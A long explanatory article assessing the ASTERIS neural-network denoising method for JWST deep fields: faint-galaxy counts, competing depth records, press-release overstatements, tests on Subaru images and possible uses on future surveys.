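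Whitler and colleagues found a density of F150W dropouts three to four times higher than an earlier JOF analysis by Brant Robertson and others had found. They attribute some of the difference to the unusually bright galaxy JADES-GS-z14-0, which raises the bright end in such a small field and so flattens the fitted curve. Robertson's method also allowed for faint objects with uncertain redshifts scattering into the sample, which Whitler's did not explicitly model.

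ASTERIS mainly adds the range between −17 and −16, where completeness is low. Many surveys use only bins with completeness above 50%. Whitler and colleagues went lower, to about 30% for F115W dropouts and 10% for F150W dropouts even in their deepest images. They then repeated the fit without the bins below 50%, and the slopes changed by less than their errors. Guo and colleagues report no such test, which would show whether the steep slope depends on the faintest candidates.

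### Fainter galaxies behind a cluster

Gravitational lensing can reveal faint galaxies without denoising. A galaxy magnified ten times looks 2.5 magnitudes brighter, but the magnified region covers only a tenth as much of the distant sky. In *The first GLIMPSE of the faint galaxy population at Cosmic Dawn*, Chemerynska, Atek and colleagues (2025) used the cluster Abell S1063 as a lens and found 105 candidates at redshifts of about 9 to 15, with absolute magnitudes from about −18 to −13. The faintest are about three magnitudes fainter than nearly everything on the ASTERIS list.

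Their slopes are shallower, at −2.01 ± 0.20 for a redshift of 9 and −2.10 ± 0.19 for a redshift of 13. The slope at redshift 13 agrees with the ASTERIS result, but the slope at redshift 9 differs by 0.44, or about 1.7 times the combined error if the ASTERIS slope has an error of 0.16. This difference could be due to chance or contamination. If half the candidates in the faintest ASTERIS bin were false, correcting for them would remove between half and nearly all of the difference.

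The lensing result is also uncertain, because the searched volume is small, the magnifications depend on a model of the cluster's mass, and few of the candidates have spectra. Chemerynska and colleagues added 15% to the magnification errors to allow for flaws in the model. They require a Lyman break of at least 0.8 magnitudes, while the ASTERIS team requires 1.3, and the looser rule can let in more nearby galaxies. They acknowledge that contamination and cosmic variance could affect their results. Searching for dropouts in the ASTERIS version of the same GLIMPSE images would show whether the two approaches give the same slope.

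The difference in slope matters for reionization. If both functions had the same density at −17, a slope of −2.45 would give 2.5 times as much ultraviolet light from galaxies between −17 and −13 as a slope of −2.01. Whitler and colleagues say that their high densities and steep slopes could mean reionization was well under way by a redshift of 10, about 470 million years after the Big Bang. Even with the shallower slope, Chemerynska and colleagues estimate that galaxies fainter than −16 contributed more than half of all star formation at a redshift of about 12. To work out how this light affected reionization, astronomers also need to know how much of the hydrogen-splitting light escapes from each galaxy, which a luminosity function doesn't measure.

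### Which models predict too few

Models of early galaxies have to account for feedback, in which radiation and exploding stars drive out gas that would otherwise form new stars. Small galaxies should lose the most gas because their gravity is weak. A large number of faint early galaxies therefore suggests that feedback was less effective than expected, or that something else made small galaxies brighter.

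Guo and colleagues highlight two models that predict fewer faint galaxies than the team found. In the feedback-free starburst model of Dekel and others (2023), dense gas turns into stars before feedback can stop it. In the model of Sun and others (2023), stars form in bursts, so a small galaxy can briefly become very bright. The team's plots also show predictions from UniverseMachine, which links galaxies statistically to the dark matter around them, and from THESAN, a simulation of reionization.

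Astronomers developed the starburst and burst explanations mainly because JWST had found too many bright galaxies. Atek and colleagues point out that these models must also match the number of faint ones. The other two surveys also find tension with theory. Whitler and colleagues report more galaxies than expected between −18 and −17. Chemerynska and colleagues find that star formation declined more slowly towards high redshift than most models predict, and that models with bursts, less dust or more efficient star formation don't fully reproduce the trend. The case for an excess therefore doesn't depend on ASTERIS or on a slope of −2.45.

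Contamination could weaken it, though. If half the candidates in every bin were false, the slope would stay the same but the densities would halve, bringing them closer to the models' predictions.

The two versions of the ASTERIS article also describe the excess differently. Guo and colleagues place it among galaxies "down to" a magnitude of about −16, while Guo places it among those at −16 and fainter. The first wording fits the data better, because only one of the 162 candidates is fainter than −16. According to Atek and colleagues, predictions for galaxies that faint differ by several orders of magnitude, so even a rough count of them could rule out some models.

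## Whether these are the deepest images ever made

In its press release, Tsinghua University describes the team's map as the most profound "Extreme Deep Field" in human history, and The Star and Chinese newspapers use similar words. Guo and colleagues don't claim this in their paper or rank their image against other fields. They call the JADES Origins Field (JOF) one of the deepest JWST datasets, but it already was before they denoised it.

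"Deepest" can refer to exposure time, 5σ depth, the faintest sources that astronomers can find reliably, or distance. The ASTERIS images hold no record for exposure time or distance. Their 5σ depth is about the same as that of a conventional stack of another field, published eleven months earlier. Nobody has compared how reliably astronomers can find faint sources in the ASTERIS images and in that stack. Gravitational lensing has already revealed galaxies much less luminous than any on the ASTERIS list.

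### Exposure time and distance

Denoising adds no exposure time. The JOF's longest total exposure in a single filter is 45.8 hours, reached in both F182M and F250M. Its F115W image has 18.3 hours, less than half of GLIMPSE's 39.1.

A field beside the Hubble Ultra Deep Field has far more exposure time. JWST photographed it with NIRCam while other instruments observed the Ultra Deep Field itself for two surveys, MIDIS (the MIRI Deep Imaging Survey) and NGDEEP. In *The rise of the galactic empire*, Pérez-González, Östlin and colleagues (2025) combined the two sets of images, for a total of up to 63 hours in F115W and 89 hours in F444W. *Galaxy Luminosity Functions at z~7-10 from Four Years of JWST Observations* (2026) puts the F115W total at about 69 hours in places by October 2026, and still ranks the field among the deepest NIRCam has observed.

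Hubble has collected light for even longer. The original Ultra Deep Field of 2004 combined 800 exposures totalling 11 days, according to Live Science's *James Webb telescope captures one of the deepest-ever views of the universe*. In *The HST eXtreme Deep Field XDF*, Illingworth, Magee and colleagues (2013) added every other suitable Hubble image of the area and reached 2,963 exposures and 21.7 days, including 117 hours in one filter. They called the result the deepest image of the sky ever and expected it to remain the deepest until JWST flew.

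The most distant candidate on the ASTERIS list has an estimated redshift of 21.0. Pérez-González and colleagues had already reported six candidates at redshifts of about 17 and three at about 25. None of these has a confirming spectrum. Guo and colleagues could not have found a galaxy at redshift 25 because their redshift fits stopped at 22.5.

A galaxy's distance is a poor measure of an image's depth, because luminous galaxies are visible from very far away. JADES-GS-z14-0, the most distant galaxy confirmed as of March 2025, is also the most luminous on the ASTERIS list.

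### Comparing 5σ depths

The conventionally stacked JOF images of Whitler and colleagues reached 5σ depths of 30.3 to 30.8 magnitudes, depending on the filter. Guo and colleagues report depths of 30.9 to 31.6 after running ASTERIS. In flux, the 5σ limit fell from 1.7–2.8 nJy to 0.8–1.6 nJy.

The gain in depth is less than a full magnitude in at least some filters. The filter that reached magnitude 30.9 started at 30.3 or deeper, so it gained at most 0.6 magnitudes. The filter that reached 31.6 gained at least 0.8. Around one faint candidate, the team reports gains of more than 1.0 in F090W and F115W. Plain stacking would need 3.0 times the exposure to gain 0.6 magnitudes and 4.4 times to gain 0.8. Different teams processed the two sets of images, so the network may not account for the whole gain.

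| Image | 5σ depth, by filter | Longest exposure in one filter |
|---|---|---|
| JOF, plain stack | 30.3–30.8 | 46 hours |
| JOF, ASTERIS | 30.9–31.6 | 46 hours |
| GLIMPSE, wide filters, plain stack | 30.7–30.9 | 39 hours |
| MIDIS and NGDEEP, plain stack | 30.9–31.5 | 89 hours |
| Hubble Ultra Deep Field, data to 2012 | 29.1–30.3 | 117 hours |

The JWST depths are all for a point source in an aperture 0.2 arcseconds wide. The Hubble depths are for an aperture of 0.35 arcseconds and aren't corrected for light that falls outside it, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

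In its best filter, ASTERIS reaches 0.1 magnitudes deeper than MIDIS and NGDEEP do in theirs. Its depths also apply to a larger area, 9 square arcminutes compared with the 2.8 where MIDIS and NGDEEP overlap. But 0.1 magnitudes is too little to decide a record, because published estimates of a single image's depth differ by more than that. For NGDEEP's F444W image, Pérez-González and colleagues give a depth of 31.3 magnitudes, *EPOCHS-DR2 I* (2026) gives 30.9, and *Synthetic JWST galaxy images in the TNG50 simulation* (2025) gives 30.7.

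Pérez-González and colleagues probably overstate their depths somewhat. To estimate the noise in an aperture, they added up randomly chosen pixels more than three pixels apart, so that no two shared noise. Neighbouring pixels, like those in a real aperture, do share noise, so their total varies more. The reported depths also don't follow the √M rule. In F277W, they give a depth of 31.5 magnitudes for both the area with 15 hours of exposure and the area with 38 hours, but the rule predicts a difference of 0.5 magnitudes.

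Calibration can change the depth nearly as much as ASTERIS does. *GLIMPSE* (2025), an early paper from that programme, gives a depth of only 30.2 to 30.5 in the wide filters. Atek and colleagues later reported 30.7 to 30.9, partly because they had made better flat fields. Pérez-González and colleagues could detect sources 0.3 to 0.4 magnitudes fainter after subtracting a background built from other exposures on the same detector. ASTERIS may be removing some of the same noise that better calibration removes, in which case it would gain less on better-calibrated exposures.

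Running ASTERIS on the MIDIS and NGDEEP exposures would test this, and it might also settle which images are the deepest. Even a gain of 0.4 magnitudes, the rough estimate for the full GLIMPSE data, would extend the depth in the best filters from magnitude 31.5 to 31.9.

Combining filters also increases the depth. Illingworth and colleagues reached magnitude 31.2 by combining all nine Hubble filters, assuming a source equally bright in each. The same calculation would give about 32.3 for the six MIDIS and NGDEEP filters combined. A claimed record therefore means little unless the depths being compared use the same filters, aperture and method of measuring noise.

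Conventional images of the JOF do not yet reach the depth reported for ASTERIS. In January 2026, the imaging paper for the JADES survey's fifth data release presented mosaics that combine the survey's images with those of 19 other programmes. *JADES* (2026), a study of dust around massive galaxies that uses the new release, gives the field's typical depth as 30.6.

### Blank sky after denoising

Astronomers usually measure 5σ depth on blank sky. In *A search for the first galaxies across >0.6 deg² of JWST imaging* (2026), for example, the researchers placed apertures 0.2 arcseconds wide on empty sky and calculated the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a measurement from the median. They multiplied it by 1.4826, which converts it to σ if the noise follows a bell curve, and corrected for the starlight that such a small aperture misses. Guo and colleagues also used random apertures,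 after masking every source the software had detected.

When astronomers simply average exposures, they can estimate how uncertain a faint galaxy's brightness is from the noise in the sky beside it. Averaging treats every pixel the same way, and nearly all the photons come from the sky, so the noise under the galaxy is the same as the noise beside it.

In the mock-star test, ASTERIS appeared to smooth empty sky much more than the pixels under a faint star. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain stack has 0.29 nJy of noise everywhere, for a 5σ depth of 31.0. After denoising, the scatter on blank sky falls to 0.145 nJy, but repeated measurements of a faint star still scatter by 0.25 nJy. The blank-sky method then gives a depth of 31.75. A star of that magnitude has a flux of 0.73 nJy, which is only 2.9 times its real uncertainty of 0.25 nJy.

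Denoising also changes the shape of the noise. In the one-pixel example, where denoising made the background 17 times smoother but detection no better, the blank-sky method would show a gain of 3.1 magnitudes, or about six if it used the median absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. Most of the remaining scatter comes from a few bright outliers, which barely affect the median absolute deviation. Masking detected sources has a similar effect, because it also excludes noise peaks that look enough like galaxies. Guo and colleagues don't specify which measure of scatter they used.

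The same uncertainties go into the redshift fits. In the invented example, the noise is 1.7 times the blank-sky figure, so using that figure would inflate every difference in $\chi^2$ by a factor of 3. A low-redshift fit that seemed worse by 9 would be worse by only 3. The team set a minimum uncertainty of 5% on each flux, but this doesn't affect a source at 5σ, whose uncertainty is already 20%.

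The team could get a more meaningful depth by adding mock stars to the individual JOF exposures, running ASTERIS, and finding the magnitude at which the measured fluxes scatter by a fifth of the true flux. Counting false detections in the same images would show how reliable detections are at that limit.

Two other results, neither of which relies on a 5σ depth, support a real gain. ASTERIS detected mock stars about one magnitude fainter at 90% completeness, with better purity, and it nearly doubled the number of real sources recovered from eight GLIMPSE exposures. But those images had less than two hours of exposure, while the JOF has between 9 and 46 hours per filter, and there is no deeper image of the JOF to check the new sources against. Guo and colleagues report detecting sources of magnitude 31 to 32 there. They give no 90% completeness limit for the field, and they could not have derived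 one from their mock galaxies, because completeness never rose above about 78%.

### Lensing and intrinsic depth

Atek and colleagues make a record claim of their own. They describe their picture of the cluster Abell S1063 as "the intrinsically deepest image" from JWST. "Intrinsically" refers to how bright the galaxies would look without the cluster's gravity. If a lens magnifies a galaxy by a factor μ, then

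$$m_{\text{intrinsic}}=m_{\text{observed}}+2.5\log_{10}\mu$$

A magnification of 10 increases an observed depth of magnitude 30.9 to an intrinsic depth of 33.4. The faintest GLIMPSE candidates have an absolute magnitude of −12, which makes them about 40 times less luminous than the faintest on the ASTERIS list.

The magnification across the GLIMPSE image ranges from about 2 to more than 100, so its intrinsic depth varies by over four magnitudes and can't be given as a single figure. The deepest parts also cover very little sky. At a redshift of 6, GLIMPSE covers an effective 4.4 square arcminutes, about half the area of the JOF.

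Lensing also enlarges a galaxy without raising its surface brightness, the light per unit of area. If the galaxy stretches into an arc longer than the aperture, some of the extra light falls outside and the gain is less than the formula predicts. A 30% error in the modelled magnification changes the intrinsic magnitude by about 0.3. The GLIMPSE team also had to model and subtract light from the cluster's own galaxies, and some of it remained near the centre.

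The JOF is the more relevant image for unlensed sky. The Tsinghua team's best candidate for intrinsic depth is probably its denoised version of the full GLIMPSE data. If ASTERIS deepened the F115W image by 0.4 magnitudes, regions magnified ten times by lensing would reach an intrinsic depth of about magnitude 33.8.

### Exposure time and mirror size

Several reports translate the gain of one magnitude into a larger telescope. A wider mirror, as noted earlier, both collects more light and narrows the blur. For a mirror of diameter $D$, an exposure time $t$ and a star of flux $f$, the starlight is proportional to $f\,D^2\,t$. If diffraction sets the blur, its area is proportional to $1/D^2$, so the number of sky photons within it is proportional to $t$ alone. If those photons dominate the noise,

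$$\frac{S}{N}\propto f\,D^2\sqrt t$$

Detecting a star 2.512 times fainter at the same S/N therefore takes a mirror $\sqrt{2.512}=1.585$ times as wide or an exposure $2.512^2=6.3$ times as long. A 6.4-metre mirror would have to be widened to 10.1 metres.

Other conditions give different answers:

| Conditions | Exposure for one magnitude | Mirror for one magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Point source, sky noise, blur set by diffraction | × 6.3 | 10.1 m |
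| Sky noise, galaxy much wider than the blur | × 6.3 | 16.1 m |
| Noise mainly from the source's own photons | × 2.5 | 10.1 m |

The second row also applies to a ground-based telescope when the atmosphere limits its sharpness. Early galaxies are compact, so they fall between the first two rows.

Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, gives the mirror widths as 6.4 metres and nearly 10 metres, while CGTN starts from about 6 metres. Both comparisons are fair for a gain of one magnitude. The ends of the JOF's depth range imply a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 magnitudes, for which the equivalent mirror would be 8.4 to 9.3 metres wide.

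Science and Technology Daily also writes that the efficiency of collecting photons rose nearly tenfold, which is too high. A 10-metre mirror would collect only about 2.4 times as many photons as a 6.4-metre one, and even the equivalent exposure time is only 6.3 times as long. Guangming Daily quotes a team member making the same comparison just after giving gains of 1.0 magnitude in completeness and 1.6 in accuracy (presumably purity). Tenfold exposure corresponds to 1.25 magnitudes, between the two, so the figure may be a loose average or 6.3 rounded up.

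The Tsinghua laboratory's English news page states that JWST can now detect objects 2.5 times fainter than was "previously possible". The factor of 2.5 applies to images made from the same exposures. Astronomers could already reach similar depths by observing for longer, as they did in the MIDIS and NGDEEP surveys.

Reaching a given depth with longer observations also takes less exposure time than Guo and colleagues suggest. They cite four days for a depth of 31 in F115W, but Pérez-González and colleagues report 31.1 after 2.6 days in that filter and 31.5 after 1.6 days in F277W. By the √M rule, reaching 32 in F277W would take about four days, far less than the month that Guo and colleagues give for F115W. Part of the difference comes from how each group defines and measures depth.

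### From 500 nanometres to 5 micrometres

The claim that ASTERIS widened JWST's wavelength range probably began as a mistranslation. Guangming Daily reported in Chinese on 23 February that the model had worked on data from JWST and from Subaru, a ground-based telescope in Hawaii. It added that the wavelengths covered start at about 500 nanometres and "stretch to" (延伸到) 5 micrometres. This is the combined range of the data from both telescopes on which the team had used the model.

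On the laboratory's English page, this becomes a claim that the technique "extends observational coverage" when applied to JWST data. CGTN went further and wrote that the model had extended the telescope's observation range. The Guangming Daily article cannot be the original source, because The Star published its English report three days earlier. Both versions probably come from the same Chinese press material. Tsinghua University's press release doesn't mention wavelengths.

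Even the Chinese sentence goes beyond the published tests, because the paper includes no image at 500 nanometres. Its shortest-wavelength JWST filter, F070W, is centred at 700 nanometres, and its Subaru images are all near 2,100 nanometres.

Calling 5 μm "mid-infrared" adds to the confusion, because JWST has a separate mid-infrared instrument, MIRI, and the paper includes no tests on MIRI images. MIRI's deepest image, from MIDIS, reached a 5σ depth of 28.75 magnitudes at 5.6 μm after 52.75 hours, according to *MIDIS* (2026), a study of unusually red sources in that image. A source at that limit is about 14 times as bright as one at the limit Guo and colleagues report for their deepest JOF filter.

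## Use on other telescopes and in later studies

The name ASTERIS refers both to a method, which consists of a network design and a training procedure, and to the models trained with it, each on one instrument's images. The method has worked on images from a second telescope, but the model trained on JWST images produced false sources there. Guangming Daily reported that ASTERIS moves easily between telescopes and wavelengths. This is reasonable for the method, given enough exposures to train a new model, but wrong for the trained models.

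### The Subaru test

The second telescope was Subaru, which has an 8.2-metre mirror. Its MOIRCS camera took the images at wavelengths near 2.1 μm in 2017, 2024 and 2025. Atmospheric turbulence blurred each star to about 0.7 arcseconds wide, roughly ten times its width in a JWST image at the same wavelength.

Guo and colleagues trained a new model on the 2017 and 2024 images, which came from one broad filter and two narrow ones. They then took eight 3-second exposures from 2025, ran both the new model and the JWST model on them, and compared the results with a plain stack of 2,088 seconds on the same field. The JWST model lowered the noise but added several false sources. The Subaru model recovered faint sources with few false ones. (One caption in the supplement credits the JWST model with both results, but the text makes clear which is which.)

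The long stack is a good reference because it has 87 times the exposure time and so, by the √M rule, reaches 2.4 magnitudes deeper. But the published comparison shows only one group of faint sources and a plot of brightness along one line. It includes no mock stars and no count of true and false detections, so it isn't enough to determine whether the gain on Subaru images is close to one magnitude. The team separated training and test images by date, which keeps their noise independent, but doesn't say whether the two sets show different fields.

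Eight 3-second exposures are also very little data. Stacking about two and a half minutes of exposures would reach one magnitude deeper without denoising. Denoising would be far more useful on a four-hour observation, where reaching one magnitude deeper by stacking takes another 21 hours. But the gain may not be the same at that depth, because it seemed to shrink when the team denoised all 168 GLIMPSE exposures.

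### Why the JWST model failed

Guo and colleagues mainly blame the atmosphere, which adds noise and blurs the image. The software rescales every image so that its noise has a scatter of about 1, but this changes only the strength of the noise, not its pattern or the size of stars in the image.

The apparent size of stars could by itself cause problems for ASTERIS on Subaru images. Subaru's MOIRCS camera has pixels about 0.12 arcseconds wide, so a star in its images is about six pixels across. In the JWST images used for training, a star at similar wavelengths is less than two pixels across. A small clump of noise in a Subaru image may therefore look more like a JWST star than a real Subaru star does.

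The density of sources matters too. In the earlier one-pixel example, 1% of pixels contained a source, and a network trained on such images correctly gave an observed value of 4 an 80% chance of being real. Suppose that someone runs the same network on images in which only 0.1% of pixels contain a source. The true chance is now

$$\frac{1}{1+999\,e^{\,2-2\times4}}=29\%$$

but the network's output stays the same. Seven in ten of these convincing sources would be noise, instead of one in five. A 24-second exposure from the ground reveals far fewer galaxies than a deep JWST exposure, so a model trained on JWST images probably expects too many.

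The team advises training a separate model for each instrument, using that instrument's own images. JWST's other cameras would also need their own models. Training each JWST model took only about a day, but finding enough exposures can be harder.

### How many exposures it needs

The 16 exposures for training the model and the eight for running it can be of different fields. Guo specifies only that the eight must come from the same instrument as the training data, so a survey could train a model on one heavily observed field and use it on its other fields. For example, the Medium Bands, Mega Science survey had too few exposures in most filters for training, but the team could still run the finished model on its images.

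The team chose eight exposures partly because deep JWST surveys typically use nine pointings and the network accepts only even numbers. For surveys with fewer exposures, they built the four-exposure version, which gained 0.7 magnitudes at 90% completeness, compared with 1.0 for the eight-exposure version. By the √M rule, a plain stack would need about 15 exposures to match the four-exposure version, which reaches about 0.3 magnitudes deeper than a plain stack of eight.

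When there are more exposures than the model has inputs, the astronomer first averages them in groups, as the team did with the 168 GLIMPSE exposures. Twenty-four exposures also divide evenly into eight groups, while 21 can be split into five groups of three and three groups of two. The team recommends keeping the groups at similar depths. If all eight groups of the 21 exposures counted equally in a simple average, the noise variance would be 4% higher than with 21 equally weighted exposures, a loss of only 0.02 magnitudes. For the four-input version, splitting seven exposures into three pairs and a single would lose 0.05 magnitudes.

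A larger drawback of grouping may be that it removes information the network could use. Guo and colleagues averaged eight GLIMPSE exposures in pairs and gave the four averages to the four-exposure version. The eight-exposure version, given all eight separately, found more of the real sources. If the noise were independent, Gaussian and equally strong in each exposure, averaging in pairs would lose no information about the sky, so this result suggests that the separate exposures contain something useful. It isn't conclusive, because the two versions are different networks and the four-exposure one was trained on single exposures, not averaged pairs.

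The team strongly discourages copying exposures when there are too few, because a noise peak in a copied exposure appears at the same place in several inputs, just as a real source would. The researchers tested eight copies of one exposure, four copies each of two, and two copies each of four, and got many false sources even in the last case.

A simple calculation shows why two copies are already harmful. Suppose that the network treats a peak as convincing if it exceeds four times the noise expected in the average of eight different exposures. With copies, the real noise in the average is higher, so blank sky produces such peaks more often:

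| Different exposures | Copies of each | Noise in the average | Blank positions with a convincing peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | × 1.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 4 | 2 | × 1.4 | 1 in 430 |
| 2 | 4 | × 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| 1 | 8 | × 2.8 | 1 in 13 |

### Large imaging surveys

Four telescopes built for large surveys are obvious candidates for ASTERIS. Euclid, a European space telescope, maps galaxies over about a third of the sky. The Rubin Observatory in Chile is designed to photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years. NASA's Roman Space Telescope has a mirror the size of Hubble's and a much wider field of view. China's Xuntian space telescope is designed to share an orbit with the Tiangong space station. The exposure counts below are approximate, and survey plans may change.

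| Survey | Exposures per filter at one position | Enough for ASTERIS? |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid, wide survey | 4, fewer where detector gaps fall | Four-exposure version only |
| Euclid, deep fields | More than 100 | Training and use |
| Rubin, main survey | 50–200 over ten years | Training and use |
| Roman, wide-area survey | A handful | Probably the four-exposure version |
| Roman, repeatedly observed fields | About 100 or more | Training and use |
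| Xuntian, wide survey | 2 in most filters | No |
| Xuntian, deep survey | 8 in most filters | Use, but not training |

These uses are only possibilities, since Guo and colleagues did not test ASTERIS on any of these telescopes, and each would need its own model. Models for Euclid and Roman could train on each telescope's most heavily observed fields and then be applied to its wide surveys. Xuntian's wide survey takes two exposures per filter over most of its area, so it would need a new two-exposure version of ASTERIS, which would presumably gain less than 0.7 magnitudes.

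Computing power wouldn't be the main obstacle to using ASTERIS on Euclid's survey. At the speed the team reports for JWST images, four graphics processors would take almost four years to denoise the survey's 14,000 square degrees in one filter at 0.1 arcseconds per pixel, while 400 processors would take two weeks.

The surveys' scientific goals are a bigger problem for using ASTERIS. Euclid and Roman measure distortions of around 1% in the shapes of galaxies to map dark matter, and the published tests of ASTERIS don't show that it preserves shapes with anywhere near that precision. Rubin looks for asteroids and exploding stars, which move or change between exposures, but ASTERIS learns to suppress faint light that appears in only one exposure. The blur in Rubin's images also varies from night to night. For all three telescopes, the safest use would be to find faint, steady objects in the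 denoised image and measure them in the original exposures.

### The plan for MUST

In its press release, Tsinghua University describes ASTERIS as "poised to become a universal platform" for missions such as MUST, its planned 6.5-metre survey telescope and the only future telescope it names. The university gives no dates for this expected use and does not describe what the model would do. Zheng Cai, a corresponding author of the ASTERIS paper, is also MUST's project manager.

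MUST is an odd example because its main product won't be images. MUST's *A collaboration to push the boundaries of cosmos mapping* describes it as a spectroscopic telescope. Small robots will align optical fibres with galaxies, and the fibres will carry the light to spectrographs. The Swiss university EPFL, a founding member since 2024, is designing the robots. The project expects MUST to have 10 to 20 times the capacity of current spectroscopic surveys.

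ASTERIS could help to choose targets for spectroscopy by denoising images from other telescopes. But the faintest objects it reveals would not be useful targets. A galaxy of magnitude 31 is already hard to observe with JWST's spectrograph, and it would be even harder to observe from the ground, where the sky is brighter.

ASTERIS could conceivably denoise MUST's spectra too, since a spectrograph also records its data on a detector, and repeated exposures could form a data cube. But each fibre sends its light to the same pixels every time. JWST images are dithered, which lets the network remove faulty pixels. Without dithering, a fault would appear in both the input and the target, and the network would learn to keep it. Someone would have to solve this problem and train a new model before ASTERIS could process the spectra.

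### Public code, data and models

Other astronomers can test ASTERIS themselves, because Guo and colleagues have released the source code on GitHub and stored the version used in the paper on Zenodo, a public archive. Zenodo also holds demonstration data, the Subaru images and the trained models for NIRCam and MOIRCS. The JWST exposures are in the telescope's public archive, and the list of candidate galaxies is available as a data file.

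With these files, an astronomer who has at least eight NIRCam exposures of a field can run ASTERIS without training anything. Astronomers could also use them for most of the missing checks, such as comparing ASTERIS with a matched filter or adding nearby mock galaxies to the individual exposures. Reproducing the JOF search exactly would be harder, because the paper doesn't list the 27 exposures that the team discarded.

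### A lensed arc in Abell S1063

*A Strongly Lensed Ultra-faint Arc at z ≈ 10* (Yu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes GAR10, a new candidate galaxy found with ASTERIS. It appears as an arc of light in the GLIMPSE images of the cluster Abell S1063. Five of the paper's seven authors also wrote the ASTERIS paper, so this is not an independent test of the model.

The researchers denoised the GLIMPSE images, searched them for sources and selected GAR10 as an F115W dropout. In the original images, its measured colours fell outside the selection limits, so the same search would have rejected it.

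However, GAR10 is visible in the original images. Its apparent magnitude is about 28, based on the luminosity that Yu and colleagues report before correcting for magnification, so it is more than ten times as bright as the 5σ limit of the GLIMPSE images. It lies right beside a bright cluster galaxy, whose light probably hindered its detection much more than noise did.

A rough calculation supports this. A source of magnitude 28 has a flux of 23 nJy, and the noise in GLIMPSE's F115W image is only about 0.3 nJy, far too little to hide a complete break. But if the neighbouring galaxy added 10 nJy to the measurements in both F115W and F150W, the flux ratio between the filters would fall to 3.3, or 1.3 magnitudes, which is the selection limit.

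Yu and colleagues credit ASTERIS with improving the detection limit. It isn't clear why that would help with light from the neighbouring cluster galaxy. That light appears in the same place in every exposure, so ASTERIS should preserve it. Searching the original images again after subtracting the cluster galaxy's light would show whether ASTERIS was needed to find GAR10.

The team modelled the neighbouring galaxy's light, subtracted it from the original images and measured GAR10 in the result. The source was below 2σ in F115W and clearly detected in F150W. A fit with EAZY gave a redshift of 9.94, with an uncertainty of about 0.3. ASTERIS can't have created the source or its break, because these measurements don't use the denoised images. The uncertainties also come from the ordinary noise in the original images, which avoids the problem of judging a denoised source by the smoothness of the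 sky around it.

A spectrum is still needed to confirm the redshift. Errors in subtracting the neighbour could distort the colours, and the noise estimate, which uses random apertures, doesn't fully account for them. GAR10 is also unexpectedly bright in F200W, which the standard EAZY templates don't reproduce. The researchers tried to explain this with either extremely blue stars containing hardly any heavy elements or strong emission lines from stars only 1 to 3 million years old. Even in the second model, the lines aren't strong enough to explain all the extra light. Both fits assumed a redshift above 9.8, so they don't test whether the galaxy is nearby.

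GAR10's estimated luminosity depends on how much the gravitational lens magnifies it. The team's preferred lens model gives a magnification of 43, with a range of 23 to 121, and an absolute magnitude of about −15.8 under the first explanation. Another model gives a magnification of about 10, which would make the galaxy 1.6 magnitudes more luminous. The preferred model would put GAR10 at the faint end of the ASTERIS candidates in the JOF, while the other would put it among the many near −17.

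The same approach would be useful for those candidates, which Guo and colleagues measured in denoised images. The brighter ones should have enough signal to repeat the redshift fits in the stacked images without denoising.

### Star sensors on spacecraft

Guan and colleagues, a separate group, trained ASTERIS for star sensors, which need the exact positions of known stars. They added simulated noise to real calibration images of 30 star spots, each in a window of 48 × 48 pixels. The table gives their averages for groups of eight images. The image score is in decibels, and the unprocessed images averaged 8.

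| Method | Image score (dB) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stacking | 14.1 | 0.49 |
| ASTERIS | 17.6 | 0.42 |
| Modified ASTERIS | 25.8 | 0.12 |

The standard version left a bit less than half as much squared error as stacking. If all of that error were noise, this would be a gain of about 0.4 magnitudes. But the image score doesn't measure detection, and the simulated noise differs from a telescope's, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the one-magnitude gain on JWST images.

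The position errors are hard to interpret. Every window had a star within about 0.2 pixels of its centre, and the researchers measured the error from the centre of the window instead of from the star's true position. A network that drew a star in the middle of the window whatever the input would have zero measured error. Testing the network on empty windows and off-centre stars would show whether this happened.

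The modified version has two changes. The first lets the network shift its sampling points separately in each exposure, to follow a star that moves slightly. The second adds a loss term that penalises errors in fine detail. Separately, they raised the image score by 1.3 and 0.6 decibels, but together they raised it by 8.3, which the researchers attribute to the changes complementing each other. The first change also cut the number of parameters by about a quarter. It could be worth trying on telescope images, where small alignment errors remain between exposures.
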